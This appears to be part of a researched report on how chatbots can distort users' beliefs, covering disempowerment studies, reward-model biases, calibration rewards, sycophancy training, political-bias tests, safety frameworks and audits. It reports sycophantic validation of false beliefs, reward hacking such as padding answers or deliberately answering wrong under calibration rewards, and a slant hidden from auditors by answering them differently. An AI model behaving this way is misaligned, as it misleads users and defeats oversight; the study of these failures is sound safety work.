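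Moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who uses a chatbot mainly for personal advice.

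Even rare events happen many times at this scale. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, Sharma and colleagues calculate that 76,000 would involve severe potential to distort reality. At Claude's rates, about 48,000 would contain signs that the user had adopted a false belief. These figures count conversations rather than people, and other chatbots' rates may be higher or lower.

The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Users who act on bad advice may never return to mention it, so the researchers regard their figures for visible harm as a likely lower bound. But when a problem is this rare, a few false alarms can inflate the count. If the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. The researchers report that over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is not precise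 enough to rule this out.

In the study, false beliefs mostly came from users' own suspicions. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. Typically, a user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on the answer. The model readily agrees with all of these users, but this distorts their beliefs in different directions, so the distortions may cancel out in an average of public opinion and still harm each person. The study looked at conversations one by one, so it was not designed to detect a small political slant common to all of them.

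Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment. Conversations in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs did too, perhaps because the users did not know the beliefs were false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted judgments that were not their own, and many of these conversations contained expressions of regret.

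The ratings show that a developer who rewarded thumbs up could reinforce some of these conversations, at least until users came to regret them. They do not prove that users prefer to be misled, because people choose whether to rate a conversation and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer.

In the same rated data, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New Claude models came out shortly before that, but the overall increase was gradual, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

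The researchers tested whether Anthropic's own training would encourage disempowering answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations designed to elicit such answers, kept the 360 most likely to do so, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 respond to each one 32 times. They then selected among the responses using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking the highest-scoring responses from larger and larger sets did not make disempowering answers much more or less common. The reward model did not favour these answers, as users seem to, but it did not reliably give them lower scores either.

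## Safeguards that keep trust in line with reliability

Developers can change a model's training, add features to its interface or test the finished model to keep users' trust in line with its reliability. Governments and researchers can also act from outside. Most of these safeguards are meant for unintended faults. A deliberate slant is harder to guard against. In the previous section's example, a new prompt raises the share of answers that favour one side of an issue from 50% to 55%.

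### Corrected reward models

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained an ordinary reward model on data with no explicit preference for length. Its scores still correlated with answer length at 0.533, so length could account for 28% of the variation in scores. The researchers then trained reward models corrected for length and used them for RLHF on two 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The correction did not lower the models' results in reasoning and knowledge.

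The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests that the bias toward longer answers keeps coming back because a reward model has to compress everything raters like into one number, and length is easier to represent in that number than concision. Models that reason before answering can also pad their reasoning.

As described earlier, correcting for length can go too far. The method that Fein and colleagues used against the hedging bias also reduced the newer reward models' preference for short wrong answers and the old one's preference for long answers, without lowering accuracy.

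Benchmarks do not measure how much less users like a system after its developer corrects biases in the reward model. People were less keen to use a system that said "I'm not sure", so a developer that stops penalizing hedges may lose some users. Developers also correct only the biases they look for and want to remove, so they would leave a deliberate slant in place. Outsiders usually cannot inspect the reward model.

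### Rewards for calibrated answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards normally gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Guessing costs nothing, so the model has no reason to admit doubt. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced an alternative, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which the model also states its confidence $q$, from 0 to 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward, which in slightly simpler notation is

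$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The term $(q-c)^2$ is the Brier score, a penalty for misplaced confidence. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model's expected reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right ($q = p$), and this reward is larger for answers that are more likely to be right.

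The details of the reward matter. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. The table shows the average reward for stating 60% confidence in that answer, claiming certainty in it, and deliberately giving a wrong answer while stating 0% confidence.

| Reward | Best answer, 60% confidence | Best answer, 100% confidence | Deliberately wrong, 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
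| Brier penalty only | −0.24 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | −0.07 | no lower limit | 0 |

With only the Brier penalty, a model does best by answering wrong on purpose, because it can then predict its own failure perfectly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that calibration rewards used alone can encourage wrong answers in this way. A logarithmic penalty causes the same problem even when combined with a reward for correctness, because it can grow without limit, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

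In the *Beyond Binary Rewards* experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse and RLCR improved it. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. It is meant to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy", which allows for a small loss.

These rewards need a known right answer, so they do not apply to questions such as whether the minimum wage should rise. A model could also be perfectly calibrated about every statistic it quotes and still quote only those that favour one side.

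### Training against sycophancy

Better reward models may not be enough to remove sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that sycophancy arises mainly in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, with preference training playing a secondary role. Earlier findings conflict. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), a 2023 study found sycophancy in pretrained models, but the result did not replicate on OpenAI's base models. An early origin would not contradict the formula from Shapira and colleagues, which applies regardless of where a model's initial rate of agreement came from.

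Consistency training targets sycophancy directly. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers recorded a model's answer to a plain question, such as what 2 + 2 is. They then added a sentence in which the user favours a wrong option, such as 5, and trained the model to answer as it had before. They used the model's own answers as targets because answers from an older model could pass on that model's weaker abilities and outdated standards.

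To check for side effects, they measured the model's accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU. They also inserted a user's suggested answer into the questions and counted how often the model chose it.

This training can teach a model to repeat a wrong answer when a user correctly challenges it. A test that measures only how often the model agrees with users would score this as an improvement. The SycoDrift benchmark by Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoids the problem by labelling each user claim for validity, stakes and openness, so the grader can recognize when agreement is appropriate.

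Consistency training would also preserve a deliberate slant. If the answer to the plain question favours one side, the model learns to give that answer to everyone, whatever they believe.

### Labels and other features of the interface

Developers can still change what users see after training. In the experiments described earlier, hedges and sources made people rely less on wrong answers, and people who clicked a button to verify an answer found false information less credible. These features help with individual claims, but links won't expose a slanted answer that contains only true statements, because the sources will confirm each one.

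Labeling AI-generated text is a popular policy proposal. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested such labels on messages about public policies. Participants saw a label saying that an AI had written the message, a label saying that a human had, or no label. The messages changed views of the policies by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much the messages changed people's views, how accurate people thought the messages were, or whether they intended to share them.

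The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes several studies in which labels did matter. In one, people found the same arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI rather than by a human. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to use or share the advice. People's opinion of a source can therefore fall without reducing its influence. Cheng and colleagues found the same with advice on personal conflicts.

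Readers can learn from a label who wrote a text, but not whether the text is reliable. Labels also help little in a chatbot, since users already know they are talking to an AI and would see the same label on slanted and balanced answers.

### Tests of political even-handedness

Developers can test a model for political slant before they release it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason.

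The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models such as GPT-4o (0.107) and o3 (0.138). Answers to neutral questions were nearly objective, while charged questions, especially liberal ones, produced moderate bias. OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. But most responses have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political (an invented figure), up to 1% of those could be biased.

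*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, November 2025) tested each model on 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics, each pair written from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. A model that wrote three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would do badly.

| Model | System prompt used in the test | Even-handedness |
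|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Its own | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Its own | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Its own | 94% |
| GPT-5 | None | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Its own | 66% |

Anthropic had recently added instructions on political balance to Claude's system prompt, while GPT-5 was tested without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably affect the results, so Claude's lead over GPT-5 may come partly from the set-up. The choice of grader seems to matter less. GPT-5's even-handedness judgments matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed with each other 85% of the time. But the judgments of models that share a political slant could also match because the models fail to detect the same bias.

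Anthropic and OpenAI both average over many topics, which can hide a slant on one of them. Anthropic's test has nine pairs per topic, so a model that failed all nine on abortion would lose only 9/1,350, or 0.7 percentage points, from its overall score. Anthropic considers even the three-point difference between 94% and 97% very small. In OpenAI's test, a rise of 0.5 in the bias score on one topic would raise the average by 0.005. A change from 50% to 55% in the answers on one issue would affect either company's overall score much less than these examples.

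A slant may also appear only in a particular product. Grok 4 did well in Anthropic's test, but Tsirtsis and colleagues found that Grok favoured pro-life posts when it ran with X's prompt for explaining them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic tested whole conversations with web search, since OpenAI excluded answers that used search and Anthropic tested only single replies.

Harrison (2025) reports on an independent study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. Many models could be prompted to take a more neutral stance, and more users then trusted them. The study measured perceived slant, so it would miss any slant that users did not notice. A more neutral answer is also not necessarily more accurate, so the extra trust may not be warranted.

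### Persuasion in company safety frameworks

Companies also test for dangerous capabilities, under frameworks that list the risks and the safeguards each risk requires. OpenAI originally tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, although its recent models had reached "medium" risk for it, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

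OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria, but did not specify which ones it failed. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its published principles, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

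Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue. Zvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company had not even kept it among the risks it continues to research. The framework's criteria are reasonable for sudden catastrophes but poorly suited to a slant that builds up over years and that a developer could in principle reverse.

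Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, with a threshold called a Critical Capability Level. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. The company told Axios that it had developed new evaluations involving human participants. Its research on manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2026) compares people who talk to a model that has been steered, explicitly or not, with a group that uses no AI.

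The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) still labels the manipulation threshold exploratory because research on severe manipulation is at an early stage. For models that reach the threshold, it recommends more protection against theft by insiders and non-state groups. Google decided against costlier security because harm from manipulation develops more slowly than other harms and society can defend itself. The same revision introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, but none for manipulation.

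A small slant would not reach the threshold in Google's framework. The framework also treats manipulation as misuse by people who gain access to a model. Google considers its background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by insiders, but they would not stop a slant that the company itself had approved.

Harmful manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's documents as a key risk category in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was rewriting that framework in August 2026, but the reported changes concerned cybersecurity, monitoring and alignment.

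### The European ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to a person or group.

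Regulators do not have to prove that a company intended the harm. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

A bank's chatbot that presents itself as impartial and steers customers into a ruinous investment could meet all these conditions. A small political slant probably would not, even if the developer concealed it. In the earlier example, a conversation moved people 0.28 points from where they would otherwise have been. A regulator would struggle to show that this appreciably impaired anyone's judgment or changed a particular vote, even though the harm across a whole electorate could be large.

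### Published instructions and outside audits

Disclosure can make a slant easier to find. Anthropic publishes the system prompt for its Claude app, along with some of the character traits it has used in training. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Anthropic warns that the prompt is not foolproof. The published prompt also does not cover products that other companies build on Claude, and those companies can choose different values within Anthropic's usage policy.

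OpenAI publishes the principles for its models in the Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the document with the views of more than 1,000 people worldwide, and OpenAI adopted some changes where the two differed. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in October 2026, with a public record of the changes. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance but kept objectivity as a firmer rule. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one because it infers that they want to hear it. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the document.

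Outsiders can test a model against its published principles. If its prompt is also published, they can remove one line at a time and retest the model, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with Grok. But a developer that wanted to hide a slant could train it into the model instead, and it wouldn't appear in either document.

Outside auditors would then have to examine the answers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* provides for independent testing of the capabilities it tracks, where available and feasible, but it no longer tracks persuasion. An auditor could ask the same questions before and after every update. Detecting a change from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 answers from each version, as calculated in the previous section, if the auditor knows which issue to watch.

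An auditor who watches 100 issues would get about five false alarms per update at the usual threshold for significance. A threshold 100 times stricter keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, but raises the required number of answers per issue to

$$\frac{(3.48+0.84)^2\,(0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.55 \times 0.45)}{0.05^2} \approx 3{,}700$$

That is about 370,000 answers from each version, which a program could collect. The auditor would have to collect them from the product people use, because the same model can run with a different prompt elsewhere. The auditor would also have to keep the developer from recognizing its questions, or the developer could give balanced answers to the auditor and slanted ones to everyone else.
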